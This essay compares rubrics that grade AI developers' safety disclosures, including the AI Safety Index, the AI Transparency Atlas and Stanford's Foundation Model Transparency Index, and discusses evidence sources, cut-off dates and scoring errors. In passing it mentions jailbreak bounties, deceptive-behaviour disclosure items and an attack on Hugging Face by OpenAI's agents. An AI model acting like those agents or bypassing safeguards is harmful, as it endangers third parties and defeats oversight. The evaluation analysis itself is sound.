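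The best argument for counting only model reports is that outside information may not match the test the developer ran. The expert scores that Reed and colleagues added for Gemini's virology test came from a harder version, in which people had to select every correct answer, while Gemini only had to pick one. Reed and colleagues disclosed this, but the mismatch shows how easily a grader could create a misleading comparison while trying to fill a gap. The developer knows which version it used and can better explain the difference.

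The choice of version can matter a lot. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier version. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models the harder version, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report, so even a very complete report from OpenAI could not have cited it.

The main argument against counting only one kind of document is that two companies can publish the same information and get different grades because they put it in different documents. If a rubric counted only system cards and had an indicator on weight security, OpenAI would get credit for the Astra card. Anthropic wouldn't, even if it had disclosed just as much, because it covers the subject in a risk report.

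Companies could respond by copying everything into one file. That would help some readers, and a few sentences are enough to meet many of STREAM's criteria. But the Astra card is already very long, and copies of the same text can end up different, as happened with that card and OpenAI's safety overview. A grader might then have to decide which version was current.

The strict rule seems right for frameworks, as long as readers treat the score as a measure of what companies have promised. It seems too strict for model reports. A detail that the developer has clearly pointed out in another document is almost as useful as one in the report itself and should earn at least some credit.

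### Counting what the main document points to

A compromise would be to count outside text if the main document cites its exact location. A reference to a numbered section of a particular risk report would qualify, but a link to a company's safety page would not. Developers, not graders, would then have to find the relevant text, and two graders should read the same passages.

Neither rubric works this way. The closest example is one of STREAM's sample answers, where an imaginary developer refers readers to page 13 of its safety framework for the definitions of its risk levels. Even there, the conclusion about risk is in the report itself, and the reference only adds background.

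US securities law has long had a similar rule, called incorporation by reference. A listed company must include certain information in its annual report, but it can often do this by referring to another document it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). For example, many companies leave details of executive pay out of the annual report and refer to the proxy statement they send shareholders before the annual meeting. They can do this if they file the proxy statement within 120 days of the end of the financial year. The text they refer to then counts as part of the annual report, and the company is legally responsible for it.

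The SEC requires the company to identify both the document and the location within it, and normally to include a link if the document is in the SEC's online archive. The company can't use a reference that would make the disclosure incomplete or confusing. It also generally can't refer to a second document that relies on a third for the relevant information.

A grader of safety disclosures could adopt most of these conditions. Under them, Google DeepMind would have got credit for human scores if it had cited the right table in each benchmark paper and explained any difference between the versions. The limit on chains of references would also be useful. For example, Anthropic relies partly on findings from the Mythos 5.1 card in its Opus 5.5 card. If it cited the exact section, a grader could accept the evidence there, unless that section only referred the reader to another document.

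The SEC's archive would be harder to replace. It keeps each filing, and a company that needs to correct one files an amendment, so a reference still leads to the same text years later. AI developers mostly publish on their own websites and can edit those pages. OpenAI revised the Astra card in September, for example, so a reference to one of its sections could have led to different results from those at launch. A middle rule would be reliable only if developers cited a dated version and kept it online.

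It would also do less for frameworks than for model reports. If OpenAI cited the GPT-4o card in its framework, readers would know where to find an example of open-ended red teaming, but not whether OpenAI intended to do it again. To deserve credit for a commitment, OpenAI would have to write that intention into the framework, which would also earn it at least some credit under SaferAI's stricter rule.

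## What happens when anything public counts?

A grader who accepts any public document can give two companies the same credit for the same information, even if one put it in a system card and the other in a risk report. This avoids the main objection to counting only one kind of document. But the grader then has to find the information and check that it is about the model being graded.

Two recent rubrics count any public disclosure. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), researchers collect the evidence and a panel of experts grades it. For the *AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025), Mamirov and colleagues wrote software that does both.

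### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. In July 2026 it published the fourth edition of its index, which has 37 indicators in six domains and covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral.

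| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests by outside experts before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on a Stanford safety benchmark | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable thresholds that trigger a response | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability | D+ |
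| Governance and accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publication of the standing instructions given to a deployed model | B+ |

The institute's researchers could use almost anything public. They drew on system cards, research papers, company policies, blog posts, and company leaders' interviews and testimony. They also used benchmark scores from other organisations and investigative journalism on practices that companies had not disclosed. In April they sent the companies a 35-question survey on subjects that public documents rarely cover, such as whistleblower protection and safeguards on internal use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

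The researchers gave seven experts on AI and its governance grading sheets that set out the evidence for each company. Each expert gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best. The sheets explain what an A or a D means in each domain, but the experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

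| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
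| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | No |

The institute gives OpenAI a C+ overall in its text but a C in its table. The C is probably right, because the institute rounded the other grades down. Anthropic, for example, got a C+ with a score of 2.66, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, but the survey probably explains only part of this. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and a good answer can fill a gap in a company's public documents. But companies that already publish a lot may be more willing to answer. Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, finished just 0.01 behind Z.ai, which did.

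Counting survey answers also stretches the meaning of "public". Google DeepMind shared its internal whistleblowing policy through the survey, and the experts could consider it. The institute prints the answers in an appendix, where anyone can read them, but someone looking through Google's own safety pages might never learn of them. The institute can't verify what companies tell it and assumes that official reports are truthful.

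The overall score covers much more than disclosure. In the current harms domain, the experts considered models' results on outside safety benchmarks and press reports of harm linked to them. xAI failed this domain, and reviewers criticized it over reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of children. A company could therefore publish more than before and still get a lower score.

### One indicator from evidence to grade

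The indicator on external safety testing before release shows how the institute combines documents. It covers who tested the model, how much access they had and how independent they were, including whether they could publish what they found. The table gives the evidence for three companies.

| Company and model | Documents | What the grading sheet records |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | System card (two passages); survey answers | The UK's AI Security Institute tested cyber abilities and misaligned behavior. Financial ties and timing "not specified" |
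| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | System card; survey answers; a 2025 blog post on external testing | Five named organisations, including US and UK government bodies, tested the model. The longest access was two to three weeks. Outside tests finished after broad internal use |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model card; survey answers | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis tested the model. The longest access was two to three weeks. Google pays testers and publishes its own summary of their findings |

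A grader with only the system cards would have had far less information. The length of access, for example, comes from a multiple-choice question in the survey. OpenAI also used the survey to explain that outside testers need its approval before they publish results from pre-release testing, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the summaries in its system card.

The survey can also get a definite answer about something a company hasn't addressed publicly. Z.ai told the institute that it had not commissioned any outside tests before release. For DeepSeek, the sheet has only "no public mention", which could mean that DeepSeek ran no such tests or that it kept them private. Z.ai has disclosed more, but both companies got an F for risk assessment. That is reasonable if the grade is for good practice, since disclosing a lack of outside tests doesn't make up for it, but it would be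 harder to defend if the grade were for completeness.

OpenAI's frankness may even have counted against it. The company disclosed that outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after many of its teams were using the model. Reviewers criticized the timing, and one of the institute's main recommendations to OpenAI is now to assess risks before broad internal use. The institute also describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose this timing, but the institute's grading sheet records that Meta finished its outside tests before broad internal use.

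Nobody outside the panel can tell how much this indicator affected the grades. If an expert weighted all six indicators in the domain equally, external testing would count for 1/36 of the overall score, and moving from an F to an A on it would add about 0.11 to that score. But the experts were free to choose other weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, published a separate score and explanation for each of their 65 criteria.

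### When the evidence closes

The institute stopped accepting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent the grading sheets to the panel the same day. Days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, so the company's risk assessment grade covers an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

The panel's evidence predates the release of Fable 5, the US government's order days later to suspend it, and an OpenAI post from 26 June. The institute's introduction mentions all three, so a reader could easily assume that the grades take them into account.

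Any index with human graders needs a cut-off date. Without one, experts reading in different weeks could grade the same company on different evidence, and a company could improve its position by publishing something halfway through the grading. The institute's cut-off is clear and applies to everyone.

Even so, the evidence comes from several dates. The institute chose the companies partly from a leaderboard of 11 April, and it retrieved benchmark scores on 14, 15 and 31 May. Some evidence was still incomplete on 3 June. OpenAI was offering $25,000 to the first person to find a reliable way around GPT-5.5's safeguards on biological risk, in a program that ran until 22 June. The panel could give OpenAI credit for offering the reward, but couldn't know whether anyone would win it.

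A single cutoff date also gives companies different amounts of time. If one company releases a model in November and another in May, by June the first has had half a year to publish further tests and the second a few weeks. A grader could instead count everything published within, say, 60 days of each model's release. That would treat the models equally, but the grader would have to wait two months after the latest release, and each company's grade would describe a different period.

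Information published late may never earn credit. The index comes out twice a year and mostly covers each company's current flagship model. If Anthropic had published new tests of Opus 4.7 in July, the tests would have missed this edition, and the next one would probably cover a newer model. Safety frameworks are less affected because they usually outlast the models they cover.

By October 2026 the July grades were missing a lot, because the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's August risk report and the release of GPT-6 Astra all came after the cut-off. The grades are still useful as a record of what the companies had disclosed by early June.

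### The AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov and colleagues wanted a method cheap enough to use on hundreds of models. Their software works through a list of items for each model in five steps.

1. It takes one item, such as GPT-5's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and writes search queries for it.
2. It sends the queries to a web search service run by the company Perplexity, which returns passages from system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories, with their sources.
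3. Three language models read the passages independently. Each labels the information as detailed, mentioned or absent.
4. The software takes the label that most of the three models chose.
5. It converts the labels to points, using a fixed weight for each item, and adds them up.

The weights favor safety. Nine items on safety evaluation are worth 25 of the 100 points, and five on critical risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, are worth another 20. The model's hardware, software and energy use together are worth only 5.

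The paper's text gives 23 items, but its table lists 36. The table is probably right, because its weights add up to exactly 100 and the project's website also lists 36 items.

Grading 50 models cost less than $3 in total. Paying a person to read just one system card would cost more. With 36 items per model, the search and all three opinions together cost about a sixth of a cent per item. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index also uses a search agent.

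The paper doesn't explain how many points a mere mention earns, or what happens if the three language models choose three different labels. On their website, Mamirov and colleagues describe a simpler scoring rule, under which an item gets full points if the information is present and none if it is absent.

The paper's own results may also come from this simpler rule. Across the 50 models, the most points were lost on deceptive behavior (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each item is worth 4 points, and all three totals are multiples of 4, as they would be if every model got either 4 or 0. If so, 37 of the 50 models earned nothing for deceptive behavior. Partial credit could produce the same totals by chance, so this isn't proof.

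A more serious weakness is that the paper reports no comparison with human graders. Mamirov and colleagues describe the software as validated because it ran on many kinds of models, both open and closed, but this shows only that it can produce scores, not that the scores are right. They could have had people grade a few models by hand and reported how often the software's scores matched.

The majority vote only partly substitutes for this. Suppose each language model wrongly labels a disclosed item as absent 10% of the time, and the three models' errors are independent. The majority is then wrong in only 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³). But all three read the same search results. If the search fails to find the right document 10% of the time, all three will usually answer "absent" in those cases. The total error rate would be about 12.5%, mostly from the search, so adding more language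 models wouldn't help much.

### How an open search goes wrong

The scores on the Atlas website contain a probable example of a missed document. The site gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 of 20 points (45%) for critical risks. Two of the five items, one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one on cyberattacks, are worth 5 points each. The other three are worth 4, 4 and 2. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a score of 9 requires one 5-point item and one 4-point item.

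The software gave Gemini 2.5 Pro full marks for one subject, either weapons or cyberattacks, and none for the other. Google had published test results on both, and Reed and colleagues had graded the results on chemical and biological weapons. Either the search missed the document or the language models misread it.

People miss documents too. The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for independent review of a company's safety evaluations, and its sheet lists "not mentioned" for all nine companies. METR's review of part of Anthropic's February risk report seems to fit this indicator. It may have appeared too late to count, or the researchers may have looked only for reviews of Opus 4.7, the model named on the sheet. In the second case, counting any public document wouldn't have helped, because the researchers were looking for reviews of one model and METR's review covered the company.

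Evidence about the wrong model is harder to spot, because the document is real and the details are accurate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the institute filled in much of the sheet on dangerous capabilities from Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro. The institute disclosed the substitution and had a good reason for it, since the newer model's card refers readers to that report for details. This approach is close to the compromise of counting whatever the main document points to.

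But the older report brought in even older evidence. The sheet for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists a trial by Panoplia Laboratories on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Another of the institute's sheets describes what is apparently the same trial and identifies the model used as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second sheet is more careful because it separates tests of earlier models from tests of the model being graded.

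In one case, the substitution hid an omission. Google told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model card didn't mention them. It added that its fuller reports, such as the one on Gemini 3 Pro, give more detail. The grading sheet nevertheless records that Google "explicitly mentioned and described all further changes in the model documentation". A reader would think Google had disclosed changes to this model that, by its own account, it had left out of the card.

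xAI's grade draws on three models. The risk assessment sheets use Grok 4.1, the sheets on privacy and watermarking use Grok 4.2, and the benchmark scores are for Grok 4.3. The sources can be out of step as well. In the sheet on protecting safeguards, the link for DeepSeek V4 leads to the older DeepSeek-R1, and the link for Mistral Large 3 leads to a Google search.

The institute also put one answer under the wrong company. Its sheet on incidents lists five emergency measures for Alibaba Cloud, including a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, and cites the company survey, which Alibaba Cloud didn't answer. The text matches Z.ai's answer, which is missing from Z.ai's entry on that sheet.

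The experts also had the original survey answers, so some may have noticed. If they weighted all the indicators equally, a change of one full grade on this one would move a company's overall score by 1/54, or about 0.02, which is small but twice the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Graders who collect many kinds of documents can also mistake promises for results. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not published a safety framework, so the institute filled parts of their framework sheets with the text of general commitments they had signed, noting that this was only for reference. In its summary, the institute acknowledges that signing raised their scores. One commitment is to appoint a leader for AI safety, but a signature doesn't show that a company has done so.

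The Atlas is more vulnerable to this problem because its three labels measure how detailed the information is, without distinguishing a plan from a finding. If a company describes its testing program at length in a policy, the software could label that "detailed", while a one-line test result might only count as "mentioned".

Some errors come from handling so much material. In its summary, the institute praises Meta because its bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) "cover catastrophic risk factors". But in its grading sheet, the institute describes Meta's program as restricted to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data. A reader can't tell which description the experts relied on.

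Readers can find these mistakes because the institute published its grading sheets and the survey answers. The Atlas website is harder to check because its score table doesn't show the passages behind its marks. It gives Grok 3 full marks for critical risks, compared with 80% for GPT-5. xAI may have published a great deal about Grok 3, or the software may have credited press articles or documents about Grok 4. Graders who use an open rubric need to publish the source for every credit, even more than graders who use only one document.

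### Should hard-to-find information earn less?

Some documents that graders miss would also be hard for other readers to find, which raises the question of whether a company should lose credit when it publishes something in an obscure place.

Mamirov and colleagues search only the public web because regulators, auditors and users have to do the same, and they argue that transparency depends on what those people "can actually access and verify". A hospital choosing a model may have an afternoon to look into its risks. If the relevant test is in a research paper that the system card doesn't mention, the hospital will probably decide without seeing it.

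Companies also choose where to publish, so a company with an embarrassing result could put it in an appendix and leave it out of the launch post. If a grader gives full credit wherever the result appears, the company loses no credit for this. Giving less credit for hard-to-find information would give the company a reason to make the result easier to find.

The main counterargument is that this grades companies on layout instead of disclosure. Two companies could publish identical test results and get different scores because one has a better website. With automated search, the score also depends on things the company doesn't control, such as search engine rankings. Chinese companies could do worse because they publish some documents in Chinese.

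How hard information is to find also depends on the reader's tools. Few people will read all 186 pages of Anthropic's August risk report, but a language model can search it quickly. Other organisations can also gather scattered information in one place. *Evaluation Cards* describes a common record for test results, and its collection already holds 101,843 results from 635 benchmarks. As these tools improve, it will matter less where a company first published information, as long as the document is public and names the right model.

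A penalty could also discourage companies from publishing information after a release. A company that finds a flaw in its safeguards three months later has less reason to write a blog post about it if the post would earn little or no credit. It could add the information to the old system card instead, as OpenAI did with its appendices to the Astra card, but that works less well for a problem that doesn't belong to any one model, such as the gap in Anthropic's contractor platforms. This argument depends on how companies respond to grades, and neither rubric provides evidence about that.

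Both sides have a point, and a single score can't satisfy both. When the Atlas marks an item as absent, the company may not have published it, or the search may have missed it. The company needs to disclose more in the first case but may only need to add a link in the second.

A grader could report two figures instead. The first would be the share of indicators for which any public document contains adequate information about the right model. The second would be the share for which the system card either contains that information or gives an exact reference to it.

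Suppose a rubric has 20 indicators. Company A has published adequate information on 14 of them, and readers can reach 13 of those from its system card. Company B has published adequate information on 16, but readers can reach only 8 from its system card.

| | Published anywhere | Reachable from the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 14 of 20 (70%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Company B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

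Company B scores higher when anything public counts, but Company A is well ahead if the grade includes only what readers can easily reach. Readers who see both scores can tell that Company B has disclosed more and could fix most of its accessibility problem by adding eight good references.

Both figures should be shares of all 20 indicators. If the second were a share of what the company has published, Company B could lower its score by disclosing something new in a blog post. With a fixed denominator, late or scattered information can raise the first figure without lowering the second.

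The first figure takes much more work to produce, because the grader has to search thoroughly before deciding that something is absent. The second needs only the system card and the documents it cites, so two graders should usually agree on it. A grader with little time could publish the second figure alone, as long as nobody presents it as a measure of everything the company has disclosed.

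## What changes when companies compile the evidence themselves?

A grader can also ask companies to gather the evidence. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, sends each company 100 questions about its main model, then grades and publishes the answers. This should turn up more than an outside search, because employees know where their company has published things. It also lets the company disclose something for the first time, or argue that it deserves a point.

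A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model. The index covers much more than safety. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its use after release, including how the company handles misuse. Each indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit.

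The index's third edition came out on 9 December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). It still appears to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news article from mid-October, describes the index as in its third edition.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
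| Who gathered the evidence | Graders | Companies | Companies for seven reports, graders for six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 100, only nine of them unchanged |
| Companies graded | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Mean score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| How often two graders agreed at first | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

### The 2025 procedure

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies, seven of which agreed to write a report. Each of the seven had four weeks, with up to two more on request, to collect information from its teams and decide what it could release. For every indicator, the researchers explained what would earn the point and gave an example of a good answer.

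The researchers also wrote reports themselves for six companies they considered too important to leave out. They searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, research papers and reports to regulators. They excluded press coverage, which the AI Safety Index accepts, because they wanted only information from the company itself.

Two graders then independently scored each company on each indicator and settled their 138 disagreements by discussion. Every company received its draft report, with scores and explanations, and could respond before publication.

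| Company | Who wrote the first report | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Graders | 46 |
| Google | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Graders | 32 |
| Meta | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Graders | 26 |
| Mistral | Graders | 18 |
| Midjourney | Graders | 14 |
| xAI | Graders | 14 |

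In one passage, the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, which are lower than the scores in its table. The table is probably right, because its scores produce the paper's overall mean of 40.69 and the lower ones don't.

The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Much of the gap comes from three companies that wrote their own, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which mainly sell to other businesses. The other four that did so averaged 36.5, and all of them scored below Anthropic, which didn't write its own report.

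A company that takes part can raise its score by gathering facts that were already public but scattered, publishing new facts, or arguing over points. Only publishing new facts gives the public information it could not have found before, so it matters how much of any increase comes from each.

### Gathering scattered facts

The best evidence on how much graders overlook comes from the six companies that didn't write reports. While team members searched by hand, a software agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 looked for the same information. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten web searches, limited to the company's own website and its pages on sites such as GitHub, and could extract text from PDFs. It returned its evidence, a list of what was missing and a proposed score. The researchers used the evidence but not the scores.

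The agent missed information that people found on 4 to 16 indicators per company, with a mean of 8. People missed information that the agent found on 8 to 17 indicators per company, with a mean of 13. The agent did better for every company except Alibaba, where each missed information on 16 indicators.

| Subject | Indicators | Missed by the agent (mean per company) | Missed by people (mean per company) |
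|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, computing power and other inputs | 34 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| The model, its risks and its release | 30 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Use and monitoring after release | 36 | 2.7 | 8.7 |

The agent missed about the same amount in all three areas. People missed almost nothing about training, but a lot about what happens after release. Wan and colleagues think this is because information about training tends to be deep in a few long documents, such as model cards, which people read closely, while information about use is scattered over many short pages. The agent could run up to ten searches for each of 100 indicators, or 1,000 per company, far more than most people would.

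There was also less to find about training. Mistral and Midjourney earned no points in that area, so the agent had little chance to improve on what people found.

Test results are usually in long system cards, while a whistleblowing policy or a procedure for reporting misuse may have its own web page. A grader who relies on close reading could therefore miss company policies, and one who relies on an agent could miss details of the tests.

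The agent also returned information that looked relevant but wasn't, a mistake people rarely made. The researchers therefore had to check everything it found, which often took expert knowledge. The comparison also counts indicators where the extra information wasn't enough to earn a point. Even so, the six companies averaged only 25 points, so overlooking information on 13 indicators per company could make a large difference.

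Companies also overlook relevant evidence. For the 2023 edition, the graders found several cases where a company's documents contained information that the company didn't think satisfied the indicator. When companies began writing the reports, the graders stopped looking for such cases, and a company that left out a relevant fact lost the point.

### Publishing new facts

The 2023 and 2024 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index provide a partial test of what happens when companies supply the evidence. In 2023, researchers searched for the information themselves. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to write reports instead, but kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for earning a point. The mean score rose from 37 to 58.

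New disclosures account for roughly two thirds of the 21-point rise in the mean. The average company disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points. Without it, the mean would have been about 44. AI21 Labs and Writer, for example, disclosed the carbon emissions from building their models. AI21 Labs also released its first model card for its model, a card that customers can use even if they never look at the index.

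However, other things changed at the same time. Cohere and Inflection declined to take part, and six companies joined. The change in participants probably had little effect on the mean, because the eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average and the newcomers scored about as well as those eight. But five of the eight had a new main model. Companies also had several weeks to discuss their scores by email and video call, whereas in 2023 they had two weeks to respond.

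Three companies had the same model in both editions, which makes them the cleanest comparison.

| Company | Model | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | 25 | 75 | +50 |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 54 | 60 | +6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 48 | 49 | +1 |

OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool wasn't accurate enough. Its own report raised its score by only one point, so either the graders had already found nearly all of its public information in 2023, or OpenAI didn't look very hard for what they had missed.

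Roughly half of AI21 Labs' 75 points were for new information. That leaves about 37 for information that was already public, about 12 more than in 2023. The graders may have missed some of this information the first time, or AI21 Labs may have published or clarified some of it between the two editions.

In the 2025 edition, Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing their own reports, and Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37. This isn't a good test of what happens when companies stop compiling the evidence, because nearly all the indicators had also changed, and Mistral's main model no longer had open weights (weights anyone can download).

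Sixteen companies had promised the White House that they would protect their model weights, but by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so, according to research by Jennifer Wang and colleagues that Wan and colleagues cite. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point on preventing theft of the weights, and some published this information because of the index. The two groups of companies are different, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Anthropic and Google both earned the point, although they cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

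### Arguing over points

In 2025, companies had a week to send a first response to their draft scores, and many then exchanged long emails or held meetings with the graders. On average, they clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs' score rose the most, by 19 points.

These averages probably don't cover all 13 companies. Scores are whole numbers, and no whole number divided by 13 rounds to 9.71, but 68 divided by 7 does. The seven are most likely the companies that wrote their own reports. If so, their mean rose from about 44 to 54 at this stage, and the replies explain at most a third of their 29-point lead over the other six, because most of that lead was already there when the graders first scored the reports.

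Ten points is still a lot. It is the whole difference between Google and Meta in the final results.

A company can use its reply to point out a document the graders overlooked, publish something new, or persuade them that its original answer was good enough. The 9.71 points include the effects of all three, along with a few changes the graders made to keep their standard consistent. Readers learn something from a newly cited document or a new fact, but not from a successful argument about an old answer. Such an argument may still make the score more accurate, since graders make mistakes that the company is likely to notice.

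Bommasani and colleagues had hoped that direct answers from companies would make scoring less subjective. But how often two graders agreed before discussing a score barely changed, from 85.2% in 2023 to 85.3% in 2024. Agreement improved only in 2025, after the researchers had made many of the indicators more specific and given companies example answers.

### Does the index measure effort?

When companies compile the evidence themselves, one with the staff to write 100 answers and attend meetings can outscore another that has published just as much. Wan and colleagues largely accept this objection, writing that scores are "considerably mediated by the effort companies put in". One company declined to take part in 2025 because its team was too busy. IBM, the top scorer, copied the format of the example answers in almost all of its own.

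Companies can also earn some points with very little work. The average score for transparency about data workers, the people who label or write training data, rose from 17% in 2023 to 50% in 2024, largely because three companies said they hadn't used any outside data workers. The other 11 companies averaged 36%.

Mamirov and colleagues object that the 2024 index depends on companies' cooperation and self-reporting. The objection about cooperation is the more serious one, because a grade that depends on a company's help is a poor guide to what a reader could have found without it. The objection about self-reporting applies to almost any safety disclosure, since outsiders usually can't check a system card either.

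But effort doesn't fully explain the scores, since OpenAI and Meta wrote reports and still scored low. Companies that write reports also seem to be more open in general. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as its terms of use or the model's weights. Companies that wrote reports earned an average of 4.6 out of six points, compared with 3.5 for the others.

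On those six indicators, the companies that didn't write reports earned about 76% as many points as the companies that did, compared with 46% over all 100 indicators. General openness therefore probably explains some but not most of the gap, although six indicators are too few for a reliable estimate.

Whether a company writes its own report seems to affect its scores on safety less than its scores on training data and computing power. On 59% of the indicators about what goes into a model, only companies that wrote reports earned a point. The same was true of 17% of the indicators about the model itself, which include most of the questions on risks and safeguards. On the five risk indicators, Anthropic scored 60% without writing a report, the same as OpenAI, while Google wrote one and scored 20%. Companies that wrote reports scored 49% on risk overall, against 13% for the six that didn't,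 but four of those six earned nothing, perhaps because they had published very little about risk.

The best defense of the index is that the effort produces a useful set of 13 reports, each covering the same 100 questions. Stanford's research center for foundation models publishes them together (Stanford CRFM, 2025). In 2025 the researchers urged companies to answer in full instead of linking to other documents. IBM, for example, listed its model's test scores for seven kinds of harm, when it could have referred readers to a technical report.

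A common format also makes it easier to see when a company stops disclosing something. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it disclosed no provider. Some companies now say outright that they won't answer. Anthropic did so for 27 indicators, calling the information proprietary, and Google did so for 30, sometimes with specific reasons such as the risk of revealing trade secrets. A refusal earns no point but, unlike silence, shows readers that the company considered the question.

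This defense has limits. Someone who reads only a company's own documents can easily miss the reports, just as they can miss the survey answers in the AI Safety Index. Putting the evidence in one place also doesn't ensure that it's about the right model. IBM labeled its harm scores as Granite 3.0 results, but the model in the index is Granite 3.3.

Companies can also decline to take part, which is a larger problem. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). If the researchers had graded only the companies that agreed, as they did in 2024, the 2025 mean would have been 54 instead of 41. The decline from 58 in 2024 would then have looked small, mainly because the least open companies were left out.

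Company reports work best as an addition to an outside search. Graders could first search for every company's information themselves and publish a score, then publish a second score after considering the company's report and replies. The difference between the two would measure how much the company gained by cooperating. If graders also marked each fact that was new, as Bommasani and colleagues did in 2024, readers could tell how much of the gain came from new disclosure and how much from better presentation of information that was already public. Searching for every company would take more work, but an AI agent could do much of it if people checked its findings.

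## Is the grade given to a model or to a company?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives Anthropic 46 points out of 100. Some of the questions behind that score are about the Claude 4 models, such as whether Anthropic tested their risks before release. Others are about the company, such as whether it discloses a policy to protect whistleblowers. The score therefore covers both the models and the company, and Anthropic might have scored differently if the graders had examined another of its models.

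Other graders have chosen different units. Mamirov and colleagues gave each of 50 models its own score. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented products built on models. SaferAI rates companies' policies, and AI Lab Watch rates what companies do.

| Graded unit | Example | Reader it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Each release | AI Transparency Atlas | Someone deciding whether to use a particular model |
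| Each product | AI Agent Index | Someone deciding whether to let an AI agent act for them |
| One flagship for the company | Foundation Model Transparency Index | Someone who wants a quick comparison of companies |
| All of a company's models together | Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | A regulator concerned about the company's total risk |
| Policies or conduct | SaferAI's framework ratings; AI Lab Watch | Someone deciding how far to trust a company's future models |

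The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to grading all of a company's models together, but they cover only Anthropic, so they can't be used to rank companies.

### How graders choose a flagship

A flagship is the one model that stands for a company. Wan and colleagues asked each of the seven companies that wrote their own reports to choose its flagship as of May 2025, in consultation with the researchers. The choice depended on the resources spent on the model, its capabilities and its effect on society. The researchers named the flagships of the other six companies.

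These criteria can select different models, since the most expensive one to build may not be the most widely used. The paper gives no weights for them, so a company could have had some freedom to propose the model it had documented best.

Eight companies appear in both the Stanford index and the AI Safety Index, and none has the same flagship in both.

| Company | Stanford index (May 2025) | AI Safety Index (June 2026) |
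|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| OpenAI | o3 | GPT-5.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
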